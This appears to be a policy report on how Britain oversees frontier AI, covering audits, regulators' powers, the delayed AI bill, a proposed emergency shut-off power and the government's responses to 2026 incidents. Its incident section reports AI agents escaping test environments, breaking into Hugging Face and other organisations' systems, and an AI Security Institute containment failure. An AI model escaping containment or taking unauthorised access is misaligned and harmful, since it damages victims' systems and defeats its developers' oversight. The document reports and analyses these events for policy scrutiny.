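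The NAO cannot punish anyone, but its reports go to the Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, which questions the permanent secretary responsible. As the department's "accounting officer", the permanent secretary answers personally for its spending. The government replies to each recommendation in a Treasury Minute, and the Treasury later reports on progress. The committee will recall accounting officers if it is dissatisfied, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury minutes progress report*, but it cannot fine or dismiss them.

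The committee does at least pursue its recommendations for years. It asked the Ministry of Defence for a plan, due by November 2018, to cut the share of empty military homes to 10 per cent or less. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) still listed the recommendation as unfinished seven years later, when about 18 per cent of the homes were empty.

### Reviews of senior officials

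The Cabinet secretary reviews the work of permanent secretaries, and the prime minister agrees the Cabinet secretary's own objectives. The government publishes those objectives, most recently in the Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary's Objectives 2026-27* (2026), but keeps the reviews private, so outsiders can't see how well Romeo is judged to be meeting them.

In May 2026 the government linked senior civil servants' pay progression to performance for the first time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister rewards “the doers not the talkers”* (2026). The government set aside 1 per cent of the senior pay bill for this. If a fifth of senior officials qualified, their extra rise would average about 5 per cent.

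The penalties for poor performance are weaker. In *How to make the civil service high-performing*, a critique for the think tank Re:State, Feeney (2026) argued that officials in many departments are more likely to die in post than to be dismissed for poor performance. The threat of dismissal can't worry many officials, though some weak performers presumably leave before they can be dismissed.

For AI, a lot depends on what reviewers count as performance. An official who tells a minister that a company's safety evidence is unsound, and so delays a popular announcement, may not look like one of the "doers" ministers want to reward. More measurement would not necessarily help. India has begun to mark its most senior officials out of 100, and the largest item, worth 20 marks, is for clearing files, according to The Indian Express' *From file disposal to output, Union Secretaries now get a report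 card* (2026). An official could earn full marks on that item by sending out bad advice promptly.

### Indicators, rankings and inquiries

The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor* tracks the civil service each year using official figures on pay, turnover, staff numbers and similar measures. It is useful for spotting trends. A bad result brings publicity but no penalty. The figures do not separate the officials who advise on frontier AI from thousands of other policy staff, and low turnover does not show that officials are good at their jobs.

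International rankings have a worse weakness, which is that a civil service can come first without being good enough. In 2019 an index from the Institute and the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford ranked Britain's civil service first among 38 countries. Crisis and risk management was one of its 12 measures. The pandemic arrived the next year, and in July 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic, flu. The ranking may still have been right, since other countries were badly prepared too. It is even weaker evidence of competence at AI oversight, which the index did not measure.

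Public inquiries examine decisions more closely than any index or audit. A minister sets one up and writes its terms of reference, and under the Inquiries Act 2005 the chair can demand documents and compel witnesses to give evidence. The Covid-19 Inquiry has been able to read what scientists told officials, what officials told ministers and what ministers wrote to each other. Inquiries can't determine civil or criminal liability, and governments can reject their recommendations. An inquiry would probably examine the handling of an AI disaster very thoroughly, but only after it had happened.

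### Why nobody appraises ministers

Ministers answer to the prime minister, the Commons and the voters, and each can remove them. If officials formally appraised ministers, unelected staff would be assessing the people whose instructions they have to follow. An outside panel would avoid this, but a minister with the support of the Commons could reasonably object that nobody had elected the panel.

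The Ministerial Code sets standards for ministers' conduct but not their competence, so a minister who fails to understand a briefing on AI does not break it. It covers matters such as honesty to Parliament, private interests and the treatment of staff. The prime minister decides what happens to a minister who breaks the code, and can dismiss one over an undeclared interest, for example.

The prime minister has more control over a minister's career than MPs or voters do, but may not know enough to judge the work. In July Burnham doubted that the Cabinet needed an AI minister, so he was not well placed to judge who would do the job well. MPs in the governing party seldom want to bring down one of their own ministers. Voters removed Michelle Donelan, the first technology secretary, in 2024, but few can have done so because of her record on AI.

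Officials apply one formal test to ministers' plans. A permanent secretary who thinks a spending proposal is improper, poor value or unworkable must ask the minister for a written order, called a ministerial direction, before going ahead. These orders are normally published, so the public can see when a minister has overruled such advice. Because the procedure applies only to spending, a decision to delay an AI law, which costs the department almost nothing, would not trigger a direction even if every official thought it was a mistake.

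### The audit trail on AI in government

The NAO's main audit of AI began with a survey in autumn 2023. It covered 89 bodies, made up of the main departments and most other government bodies with running costs above about £83 million a year, according to Government Transformation's *NAO: Government needs to tackle AI barriers to realise benefits*. Horton (2024) reported in *AI not widely used in government* that the published percentages are based on 87 of them.

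In *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), the NAO reported that 37 per cent of these bodies, or about 32, had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them. In answer to a separate question, 70 per cent said they were piloting or planning AI, typically with four uses in mind. Because the bodies were describing themselves, the survey is decent evidence of how far AI had spread but little evidence of whether it worked.

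After the general election, the Public Accounts Committee put 58 questions to three officials on 30 January 2025, including two permanent secretaries, Sarah Munby of DSIT and Cat Little of the Cabinet Office, according to the transcript on the UK Parliament site. The committee reported in March, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), that 21 of the 72 old computer systems that government considered most risky still had no money for repairs. Departments had published only 33 records of the algorithms that help them make decisions. The committee was also "sceptical" that DSIT's reforms would close the skills gap after earlier attempts had failed.

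It made six recommendations, which divide into 13 parts. In June 2025 the government agreed to all 13 in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) and set a date for each. The main sources for what happened next are the Treasury's progress report of December 2025 and a letter that Emran Mian, Munby's successor, sent to the committee on 18 May 2026, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises.

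| Part | What the committee wanted | First target | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Funding for the riskiest old systems | Winter 2025 | Treasury marked it done, October 2025 |
| 1b | A way to measure what old systems cost | January 2026 | Now autumn 2026 |
| 1c | Tracking of money for repairs | January 2026 | Now autumn 2026 |
| 1d | Action on poor data and barriers to sharing it | October 2025 | Treasury marked it done, December 2025 |
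| 2a | An update on algorithm records | January 2026 | Over 90 records online by December 2025 |
| 2b | An update on spending controls for high-risk AI | October 2025 | Treasury marked it done, October 2025 |
| 3 | An explanation of how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | DSIT replied in May 2026, and again in July |
| 4a | A system for learning from pilots | May 2026 | Guidance and case studies online by December 2025 |
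| 4b | A plan for spreading successful tools | May 2026 | Proposal in development in December 2025 |
| 5 | A public plan for buying AI | January 2026 | Now September 2026 |
| 6a | A digital roadmap with milestones and clear responsibilities | October 2025 | Treasury marked it done, December 2025 |
| 6b | AI progress in annual reports, and digital leaders on boards | June 2026 | Now December 2026 |
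| 6c | Senior digital officers inside departments | June 2026 | Now December 2026 |

Some parts described as "done" still had work outstanding. The Treasury marked part 1d as implemented in December 2025 but said that DSIT "will set out" the work in a forthcoming roadmap. For part 2b, a new framework for managing AI risks had not yet been published, though some departments were already using it.

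Part 1a is odder, because DSIT told the committee in May 2026 that its 2024 data were too incomplete and out of date to produce a ranked list of old systems across government (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since officials could have ranked departments' bids for repair money without such a list. But without an up-to-date list of the riskiest systems, it is hard to be sure that those systems get the money. In October the government was still promising an action plan on old systems by the end of the year.

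On 4 June 2026, the committee also complained that the government had marked several recommendations from another of the committee's reports, on technology suppliers, as closed when they were incomplete, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026).

In his reply on skills of 11 May, quoted by Beyond the Vote, Mian acknowledged that the Government Digital Service sets standards and runs programmes but does not directly control whom departments hire or what they pay. The committee had therefore asked DSIT to fix something that DSIT could not fix alone. The committee wrote again on 16 June, and Mian answered on 14 July with more about measurement and public reporting. His July answer, on the UK Parliament site, said the training scheme Get Tech Certified had yet to launch, although in May he had apparently said that it had 10,000 learners in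 its first three months, perhaps in a pilot.

Munby had given the evidence and Mian had made the later promises, but by the end of July their department no longer existed. The committee can recall an accounting officer, but this works best when the same person, or at least the same department, is still responsible. In October Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science and Technology Committee, said that the department's abolition had highlighted concerns about who was driving digital change. Her committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) also found that the government could not publish annual figures for its spending on that change.

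Some secondary accounts of the government's response are unreliable. Beyond the Vote labels the government's position "partially accepts", but the Treasury recorded agreement with every part, and Mian said DSIT would deliver the recommendations in full. An October 2025 update to *UK Parliament Warns Government Risks Falling Behind on AI Adoption* (Werner, 2025) describes a new AI Oversight Board under the technology secretary. The Treasury's progress report two months later does not mention the board, although it covers steps as small as workshops for senior officials. The board probably never existed in the form Werner describes.

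The audit had some effect. The number of algorithm records almost tripled in less than a year, and officials had to explain every missed deadline in writing. But two and a half years passed between the survey and Mian's revised dates, and frontier models improved greatly in that time. All 13 parts also concern the government's own use of AI, so completing them would provide little evidence of whether officials could judge a developer's safety case.

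### What a direct test would look like

The simplest test would be an exercise in which examiners write a realistic safety case for an imaginary model and hide errors in it. For example, the company might have tested the model with too little computing power, or tried its safeguards only against single questions. A group of policy officials would have a few days to advise a minister on it, first alone and then with help from the AI Security Institute. The examiners would count the errors the officials found each time and check whether the advice made the remaining uncertainty clear. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the state's competence depends on the institute.

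If officials object that publishing the results would reveal weaknesses to hostile states and companies, the examiners could publish the scores and keep the scenario secret. Keeping everything secret would hide the weaknesses from the public too. In 2016 a rehearsal called Exercise Cygnus showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe flu pandemic, and the government did not publish the findings until October 2020. The Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months. A similar rule for AI would need a shorter interval, since the AI Security Institute had existed for less than three years when it wrote its first trends report.

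Forecasts would test whether officials understand where the technology is going. Officials would give probabilities for events with a clear date and outcome, such as whether an openly available model will match Claude Mythos Preview on the institute's cyber tests by a certain month. The Brier score, a standard way to mark such forecasts, is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An official who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average over many questions is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, so an adviser who averages more than that over a long series would have done better by giving 50 per cent every time.

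Nobody can score the institute's November letter to Burnham by this standard, because it gave neither a date nor a probability for AI outrunning human control. Leaving them out may have been honest. Forecasting also works poorly for rare disasters because there are too few outcomes to score, so officials would have to forecast the steps that could lead to one.

The third possibility is a small panel of outsiders with security clearance, who could compare what officials told ministers about AI two years earlier with what experts knew then and what happened afterwards. Some officials would write more cautiously if they expected this, which is the usual argument for keeping advice private. The delay and a ban on naming individuals would reduce that problem but probably not remove it.

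Outside reviewers and then a Commons committee recently examined another technical body in a similar way, the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the Office for National Statistics. Problems there emerged in 2023, and in November 2026 the authority accepted the committee's findings and agreed to revisit its leadership structure (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full*, 2026). Ministers can't easily check the work of statisticians or AI testers, so they need outsiders who can, but three years would be a long time to wait for equivalent findings on AI.

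The NAO could run the exercise without breaking the rule against questioning policy, because testing whether an official can find a planted error doesn't require judging the merits of a policy. It would need to borrow examiners who understand frontier models. Preferably, some would come from outside the AI Security Institute, because the institute's own advice would be part of the test. Ministers are harder to include, since nobody can order them to sit an examination, but Burnham could put one of these safety cases on the agenda of the new Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

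## Regulators and legal powers: what government can compel

An official who found a serious error in a company's safety case could warn a minister, but neither could order the company to correct it. Britain has no general AI law. Regulators apply existing laws on subjects such as privacy, discrimination and online safety to any product that uses AI.

This sector-by-sector approach has advantages. If a bank's model rejects loan applicants because of their race, the bank has broken the same law as if a clerk had rejected them, and people who already know banks can investigate. The approach works less well for a model whose general capabilities make it dangerous. A regulator's powers mostly depend on who is using a product and for what, and the public does not use a model before its release.

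### One model's route to the British public

Suppose an American company trains a model in the United States, finds that it is exceptionally good at hacking, and decides to sell it in Britain anyway. If the training data includes personal information, the company may have to answer to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. But no British body can require the company to announce the training run or to test the model for dangerous abilities.

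Before the release, the AI Security Institute can ask for the model, but the company can refuse. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block an AI system if serious risks came to light at this stage. He gave one example, a 2025 Act that sets conditions for automated decisions, and said that most other regimes check compliance after release (Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission have no power to refuse or pre-approve a new AI product. So none of the three could delay this model because of its hacking skills.

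Much more law applies once the model is on sale. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the live web or let users share material with each other, and ministers have taken powers to extend it to the rest. An employer who uses the model to sift job applications must obey equality law. Someone who loses money because of the model can sue. But the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, so it largely does not apply to a private company that uses the model, as Chakrabarti pointed out.

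Regulators can sometimes force a product off the market. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a service that breaks the Online Safety Act, and the ICO can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully. Neither power fits a model that is dangerous only because it can break into computer networks. If the institute bought access after the release and confirmed the danger, ministers could publish the finding and ask the company to withdraw the model, but they would have no clear power to compel it.

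Chakrabarti compared this with medicines, which need approval before anyone can sell them. Narayan replied that AI is more like the internet. He has a point, because a drug company seeks approval to treat a particular illness, whereas a general-purpose model has more uses than any regulator could examine. But an approval system could be limited to a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, which the institute already knows how to test.

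The government has not checked systematically where existing law falls short. In 2023 the Commons science committee asked for an analysis of the gaps. Narayan told Chi Onwurah, who now chairs that committee, that he had not seen a single review covering AI as a whole. He described one gap, involving chatbots, that the government had found and acted on, but he could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for others. Ministers may be right that existing law covers most harms, but they were relying on regulators and the public to tell them about the exceptions.

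### What regulators can afford to do

At least 13 regulators have responsibilities that relate to AI. Three of them gave evidence to the human rights committee on 4 February 2026, and Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the equality commission, said money was the greatest obstacle. The commission, which has to cover every kind of discrimination in Britain, has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Stephenson said the freeze amounted to a 35 per cent cut. The AI Security Institute gets almost four times the commission's budget.

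Regulators usually want bigger budgets, but it is easy to check whether a budget has been frozen. The witnesses also said that equality law already gave them most of the powers they needed to tackle discrimination by AI, and that they mostly reacted to problems because they couldn't afford to look for them. The committee was asking about human rights, so the evidence about powers might give ministers only limited comfort. A regulator with all the powers it needs to act against a biased recruitment tool could still have none to deal with a model that escapes its developer's control.

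Ofcom is in a better position because, according to Narayan, it was hiring many more machine-learning engineers. The government has also set up a fund to help regulators build AI skills. Narayan worried that offenders would automate faster than the people trying to stop them.

The ICO's recent work on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, shows what a regulator can do under an old law. In October 2026 it asked organisations how they were managing the risks and set out what it expects of them. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO suggested registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. The ICO will use the answers in a statutory code of practice. The guidance is useful to a company whose agents handle customers' data, but the duties concern personal data, so they are of limited use against an agent that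 attacks a power station.

Computer Weekly reported that the regulators wanted a body to coordinate them, while committee members were strongly interested in a dedicated AI regulator. Four regulators have worked together on digital matters since 2020, but at least nine others are outside that arrangement. The committee later called for an AI bill.

Narayan had already given it the government's case against a major change. He argued that regulators enforce the law after a release, while the institute studies models beforehand and helps companies reduce the risks. When Onwurah asked whether the institute should have a statutory basis, Narayan said he had seen no reason for one, because its access to unreleased models was unmatched anywhere in the world, though he would keep the question under review. His answer was reasonable in February, but the autumn's dispute over access to American models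 greatly weakened his main reason.

### "Wait and see" in finance

Britain's financial regulators are among its strongest, but MPs still thought they were moving too slowly on AI. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of a "wait and see" approach to AI that could expose customers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI, and guidance from the FCA by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI.

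The committee also wanted the Treasury to use its power to designate a technology supplier as a "critical third party" if the supplier's failure would threaten the financial system. Regulators can then set rules for that supplier and demand information from it. The Treasury had held this power for more than a year but had not designated any suppliers.

The FCA says its existing rules already cover AI, because firms must treat customers properly whatever software they use, and senior managers are personally accountable. Later in January it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance in the long run. This caution has some merit, since detailed rules written for the chatbots of 2024 would have suited the agents of 2026 badly. Leaving the designation power unused is harder to defend, because banks that depend on the same model can all fail together when it fails,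 even if each supervises its own use well.

### The law Labour promised

Labour won the 2024 election after promising an AI law. The King's Speech that July said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

Ministers first planned a short AI bill. A witness told Parliament's human rights committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" and that the consultation had reportedly slipped into the following year. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put off the short bill in favour of a longer one that would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next parliamentary session. That session began in May 2026, and by early December the government had not introduced either kind of AI bill. A private member's bill on superintelligence is a poor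 substitute, because few private members' bills become law.

Narayan still seemed open to legislation in October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, sounded much less keen. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had suggested the day before that developers must allow independent testing of their models, and the BBC asked Reynolds whether the law could force them to. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he answered that Britain might then lose access to frontier models, which would be "counterproductive". He said that countries with rules but "no one to regulate" are as badly off as those with all the companies and no rules.

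### Why the bill never came

A shortage of people who could write the bill is probably the weakest explanation. The government proposed 64 amendments to its cyber security bill in 2026, after abolishing the department that wrote it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. It can evidently draft law on difficult technical subjects. But officials also have to decide which models count as powerful and what a company must prove about them. Departing ministers and a reorganisation would have slowed this work, but they don't explain why the government did not even hold a consultation in more than two years.

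The copyright dispute made an AI bill riskier for ministers. Writers, musicians and publishers object to companies training models on their work without permission. A Lords committee has urged the government to support licensing rather than weaken copyright law for "speculative AI gains", according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*. Any bill with AI in its title would attract amendments on copyright, and the government could lose some of the votes in the Lords. This risk helps explain why the bill was delayed in 2025. Ministers could still have introduced a narrow bill on testing and fought off the amendments, as governments often do.

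Some ministers think that a law would soon be out of date. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might not suit what was coming. When the Lords debated chatbots in March 2026, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, argued that ministers needed a broad power to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations because no stable technological line separates one kind of chatbot from another. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* reports that Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on online safety, objected that this gave one person in one department "absolute power" to change what Parliament had spent years debating. Whether or not the power was too broad, it showed that the government could legislate for a technology that keeps changing, so the pace of change is a better argument for a flexible AI law than for no law.

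That leaves the United States and investment, which are hard to separate because much of the money and nearly all the leading models are American. Reynolds's answer is the clearest official evidence that ministers now avoid legislating for fear of losing access. Britain is a fairly small market, and a company that disliked its rules could launch elsewhere first.

The available figures suggest the danger is real but fairly modest. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. In the European Union, which, unlike Britain, has a general AI law, the figure was 11 per cent. Even if the law caused the whole difference, it affected about one release in 25. The comparison is limited because the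 EU is a much bigger market, so companies have more reason to put up with its rules. A simple count also gives a minor update the same weight as a model that could transform cyber defence.

Avoiding legislation also did not protect the institute's access to models in September 2026. Reynolds could argue that a law would have made the quarrel with Washington worse, and he may be right. But ministers have moved from promising a bill, to postponing it, to arguing in public that its central requirement would be a mistake. This suggests that they probably no longer want the law, rather than that they are unable to write it.

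### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In the absence of an AI bill, MPs and peers have tried to attach AI rules to a bill about something else. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates regulations from 2018 that make operators of essential services protect their computer systems. The existing rules cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. The main additions are these, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*:

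| Organisations | Which ones the bill would add |
|---|---|
| Data centres | Those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 if they serve only their owner |
| Managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT | Some medium and large ones |
| Companies that remotely control household appliances' use of electricity | Those controlling at least 300 megawatts |
| Critical suppliers to any regulated organisation | Those a regulator designates because their failure could seriously affect the economy or daily life |

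A regulated organisation would have to send its regulator a basic notice within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. The organisation would also have to report some serious breaches that had not yet interrupted its service, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Penalties would depend on turnover, so a large company could not treat them as a minor expense.

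Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company that runs hospitals' IT systems, and the company notices at nine on Monday morning. The company must send the notice by nine on Tuesday and the report by nine on Thursday. The agent's developer might have noticed something wrong on Sunday, but these rules would not require it to tell anyone unless a regulator had designated it as a critical supplier. ITPro reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, warned that any new reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident and not to AI companies. She raised this problem when the government put forward its security package in October.

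Ministers deliberately kept the bill's scope narrow. In a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that the government regulates "only where we must". Several peers wanted the bill to do more. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the definitions, mainly to find out whether the bill already covered large language models. Lord Tarassenko sought legal powers for the AI Security Institute. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend new sectors for regulation, but the government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq.

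The bill's slow progress suggests that an AI law may not produce quick results. The government announced the bill in July 2024 and introduced it on 12 November 2025. MPs passed it on 16 June 2026 and the Lords began detailed work in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, noted that by November 2026 it had been in development for more than five years, including preparation. That month the Lords National Resilience Committee said the bill still fell short of the standards the country needed.

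### The emergency shut-off power

The best-known amendment would have let ministers shut down an AI system in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first version with the support of Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, and 11 MPs from several parties. As Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes it, the secretary of state could order the shutdown of an AI system, or the data centre running it, if the system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have to install equipment to make this possible and rehearse its use. They would get as much notice as possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. After a shutdown, they would have to reduce the risk and monitor for further incidents before restarting.

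Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords in September, arguing that the government lacked a clear legal right to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Britain cannot simply turn AI off." The spokesperson added that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, and that companies were responsible for developing their products safely.

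The government is right about a model that runs in Virginia. If a British minister closed every data centre in the country, the model would continue attacking British hospitals, and the hospitals would lose many of their own computer services. But the amendment's supporters had other cases in mind. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, was thinking of criminals using a British data centre for an attack, or a company developing a dangerous system in Britain. The government's statement did not address either case.

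Ministers may not have opposed every power of this kind. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. The bill would also let ministers instruct regulated organisations in response to a cyber threat to national security. *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hunton, gives the example of isolating high-risk networks. Since the bill covers data centres, a minister could perhaps use this power to cut off a system that was out of control. But an operator's lawyers might disagree, and without a duty to rehearse, the operator might be trying to cut off a system for the first time during an attack.

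### The government's own AI clause

In mid-October the government added an AI clause of its own, and accounts of it differ considerably. Smith, writing in UnHerd shortly afterwards, thought it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and punish those who refused. An AI company could fall within the bill if an energy company or data centre used its model, because a regulator might then treat the AI company as a critical supplier. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes.

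Jack Miller, the chief technology officer of an AI security company, thought the bill did too little. After MPs debated the clause on 24 November, he described it as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. In *Cyber security*, he objected that companies could not lose oversight of agents they had never supervised. He also pointed out that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

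The two may have been emphasising different parts of the same clause, or the government may have changed it in between. Either way, a minister who can't give the Commons an example of how the power would be used has not settled what it is for. Miller's reading would let officials ask what went wrong after an agent had attacked a hospital's network. Smith's would let them require tests before anything had gone wrong, at least where an essential service depended on the model, which would bring the government close to a version of the power that Reynolds argued against on 6 December.

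The bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, when peers would consider the Commons' changes. Both Houses must agree on the text before it can become law.

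## Responding to AI incidents: the tests of 2026

Ministers had no AI law to enforce, so they had to respond to the incidents of 2026 with warnings, requests and existing defences. In three cases, enough dates are public to measure how quickly they acted.

| Incident | How the government found out | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic's announcement, then the AI Security Institute's tests | Letter to business leaders | 8 days from the announcement |
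| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, July | Probably from the companies' public statements | Statement to Parliament | 48 days from OpenAI's admission |
| Attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, November | The department noticed unusual activity | It took its online services down | Same night |

The last column is only a rough guide, since turning off a website takes less thought than deciding how to treat OpenAI. But the government was slowest when a developer had lost control of its own system, the case that matters most for governing frontier AI.

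### The warning in April

Anthropic launched Mythos on 7 April, according to Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate*, and the institute published its test results six days later. Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis wrote to business leaders two days after that. They reported the institute's assessment that frontier models' capabilities were now doubling every four months, compared with every eight before.

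Ministers advised firms to meet the new threat with the same precautions that protect them against ordinary criminals. They asked boards to discuss cyber security regularly, rehearse for a serious attack, get the government's basic security certificate and sign up for free alerts from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The advice was sound, because most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as old software and poor passwords. But ministers set no deadline and created no way to check who had followed it.

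The two ministers also promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". It is now due on 9 December, almost eight months after their letter. The change of prime minister in July may explain some of the delay.

Government technical staff moved faster. By June the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC and DSIT set up, had run weekly hackathons where teams from nine departments used frontier models to search their own public code for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that they made 407 findings, some serious and previously unknown. The departments fixed every critical or high-risk flaw they judged exploitable.

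The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, excluding salaries, which is very little for a government IT project. The teams' main difficulty was checking possible flaws as fast as the models flagged them, so the number of skilled staff still limits how much a department can fix.

The hackathons also depended on American companies, and in June the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models for almost three weeks. But the teams had found that many models slightly behind the frontier were about as good at scanning code if engineers set them up well. Such a ban should therefore do less damage to this defensive work than to the institute's testing, which needs the exact model a company plans to release.

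### The breach at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* dates the escape to between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but could not identify the model. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, OpenAI learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's announcement.

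OpenAI could not have warned them early about something it had not noticed, and there is no public sign that ministers heard before anyone else. The timing was also unlucky, because OpenAI's admission came the day after Burnham abolished DSIT, when many of the officials who would normally have advised on it were changing departments.

More incidents followed. In late July Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The AI Security Institute disclosed its own containment failure in early August. Within a day or two, Narayan said in The Indian Express' *Why AI companies must keep testing powerful AI models* that the agents' actions had failed and that the institute had "stopped it quickly". The institute itself used the less reassuring phrase "sustained, potentially harmful activity".

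Narayan reported to Parliament on 7 September, three days after the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to ask about the Hugging Face breach. The summer recess probably explains much of the delay. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he treated the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute as examples of one problem, in which people give an agent a task, leave it alone for hours or days, and find that it has done things they never intended.

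British law is clearer about the victim of such a breach than about the developer. A British company in Hugging Face's position would have the same duty to report a personal data breach as if a human had attacked it. Mondaq's lawyers thought it less clear how computer misuse offences apply to an AI agent's actions, or who is responsible for them.

Requiring developers to report incidents would have helped only a little in July. If OpenAI had had to tell the British government within 24 hours of learning about the breach, officials might have heard on 17 July rather than 21 July, but by then the agents had already been out for several days. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will achieve little unless companies also watch what their agents are doing. He cited an OpenAI agent that got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's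 public health insurance scheme, an incident that took months to come to light.

That is a good reason to require companies to monitor their agents as well as report on them. Reporting is still useful, because officials who hear about one escape can ask other developers to look for similar ones. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. As of October, none of the companies involved had been punished.

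### The October package

Narayan announced the government's fuller response on 12 October, twelve weeks after OpenAI's admission. He cited the Australian case and told reporters it was "likely, if not inevitable" that someone or something would breach Britain's defences too, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came a little over six weeks later.

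The most concrete part of the package was an urgent extension of the work using frontier models to find vulnerabilities in the government's own code. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the written version for Parliament, reports that two pilots found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code belonging to 18 departments. The pilots found more than three times as many vulnerabilities as the hackathons and covered twice as many departments.

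He also mentioned in his speech that the time taken to fix weaknesses had been cut from 50 days to eight. Those are median times for flaws in the domain name system, the internet's address book, and so cover fewer weaknesses than his audience might have thought. Attackers can use such flaws to send people to fake websites. For other kinds of flaw, the median fell from 53 days to 32. The figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, a press release from February 2026, before Mythos existed.

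Both improvements are useful, and the service scans about 6,000 public bodies. But fix times are measured only from when the service alerts an organisation, and half of the other flaws still took more than a month to fix after the alert. In December the NCSC advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

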